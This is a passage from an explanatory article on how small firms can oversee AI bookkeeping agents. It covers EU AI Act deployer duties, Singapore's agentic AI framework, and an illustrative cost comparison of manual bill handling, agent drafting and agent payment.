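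The same twenty bills can be used for some of these measures at once. If the bookkeeper enters them by hand before looking at the agent's drafts, she keeps up her skill, commits to her own answers first and ends up with twenty properly checked bills. She only has to make sure they were picked at random using the spreadsheet.

### What the law and official guidance expect

The wholesaler is in Ireland, so the European Union's AI Act applies to it. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it under their own name, and a deployer as whoever uses a system under their own authority (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The vendor is therefore the provider and the wholesaler is a deployer. The Act does not cover the garden centre or the American building-supplies merchant unless someone in the EU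 uses what their agents produce.

The duty to support AI literacy already covers the wholesaler. Since February 2025, deployers have had to see to it that their staff know enough to use an AI system sensibly and to recognise the harm it can do. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 changed parts of the Act. Under the current wording, firms must "take measures to support" literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

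The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, says the literacy duty applies to firms of every size and extends to contractors who run the system for them. A firm does not need a certificate or an AI officer, but the regulator advises keeping a record of any training, because a lack of literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care if something goes wrong. For the wholesaler, an afternoon spent on the agent's past mistakes, with a signed attendance sheet, would be a reasonable start.

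The heavier duties, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, apply only to high-risk systems. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and must monitor the system. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, and tell workers before using such a system on them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, now gives 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

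An agent that only pays suppliers or orders stock is probably not high-risk. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas that the rules cover, and neither task falls within these. But the wholesaler could enter a covered area if it asked the same agent to sort applications for a driver's job or decide which café owners may pay in 30 days. The credit category concerns people, not companies, so the decision about payment terms would matter most where the café owner is a sole trader.

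The vendor's description of its product also matters, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) bases classification on the purpose stated in the provider's instructions, contracts and advertising. If a vendor presents an agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the agent as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements suggest otherwise. The draft covers only classification, so it leaves open what obligations a firm would have if it used such an agent only for bills.

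A firm can also take on the provider's much heavier duties by using a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose. The wholesaler could take on these duties if it used the vendor's bookkeeping agent to sort job applicants. Splitting the sorting between two agents would not avoid this, because the Commission assesses components that jointly influence a decision as one system, according to a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

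Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a governance framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* records a revision on 20 May. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the framework has four parts: assess and limit the risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable users to use the agent responsibly. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary and that the framework also covers firms using agents built by others. Whether or not firms follow the framework, they remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

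The wholesaler's routine fits this guidance well, except that the firm has only a bookkeeper and an office manager to carry it out. In INTHEBLACK, David Lee Kuo Chuen, the business professor who proposed treating agents like employees with signing powers, interprets the framework as calling for a sponsor in the finance chief's office, a controller, an owner for the agent, an owner for the data and someone responsible for internal audit.

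Its routine is stricter than Article 26 in some ways, such as including planted errors and practice at stopping the agent. But keeping logs for only six months would not be enough for a firm whose accountant looks at the books once a year. IAPP adds that many mid-sized companies have a retention policy but cannot show that it covers their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

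### When the checking costs more than it saves

Suppose the bookkeeper needs six minutes to handle a bill by hand, her time costs €30 an hour and the agent costs €500 a month. If the agent only drafts payments, she spends two minutes on each bill. If it pays bills itself within limits, she still has to approve a fifth of them, which takes three minutes each. The firm reconciles its bank account every day either way.

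| Each month, for 400 bills | By hand | Agent drafts, bookkeeper pays | Agent pays within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling or approving bills | 40 h | 13 h 20 min | 4 h |
| Daily reconciliation | 5 h | 5 h | 5 h |
| Checking a sample of 30 | none | none | 3 h |
| Planted errors, practice and drills | none | 1 h | 4 h |
| Staff time at €30 an hour | €1,350 | €580 | €480 |
| Subscription | none | €500 | €500 |
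| Total | €1,350 | €1,080 | €980 |

The agent saves the wholesaler €370 a month, but €270 of that comes from having it read, match and draft. Letting it pay on its own adds only €100 a month, so one extra misdirected payment of €1,200 each year would cancel that gain. These figures are invented and leave out setup costs, but any firm can replace them with its own after a month of drafts. Many will probably find that the authority to pay is worth less than they expected.

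The sample, the drills and the subscription cost about the same however many bills there are, so on these figures the paying agent saves money only above about 263 bills a month. A firm with 120 bills a month, like the garden centre, would spend €510 processing them by hand and €896 with the agent. The agent would save it money only if the subscription cost less than €114 a month.

A firm can make an agent more affordable by checking its work less, and presumably many will. But part of the saving is illusory, because there will be just as many errors and the firm will catch fewer of them. If a firm cannot afford the checks needed for an agent that makes payments, it can use one that only drafts them.

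Some tasks should stay with people even if a cost-benefit calculation favours using an agent. A firm should not give an agent authority over work that nobody can check without redoing it. Nor should it let an agent take actions that are both ruinous and irreversible unless a person has to approve each one. If the firm needs the vendor's help to switch the agent off, it should wait to give the agent authority until it can do so itself.

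Employees may still use agents even if the firm decides against adopting one. Nick Perrett, who designs such systems, warns in INTHEBLACK that employees whose firm ignores AI will find their own free consumer tools. The owner should ask what staff already use and offer them an approved tool, even if it can only read and draft.

The worst time for a wholesaler to hand its bills to an agent may be when its bookkeeper gives notice, though that is when it most wants to. She is the only person who knows which credit notes come late and what a box of napkins ought to cost. An agent could take over her work the day she leaves, but nobody left in the office could tell whether it was doing the work properly. The firm would do better to have her train the office manager before buying the agent.
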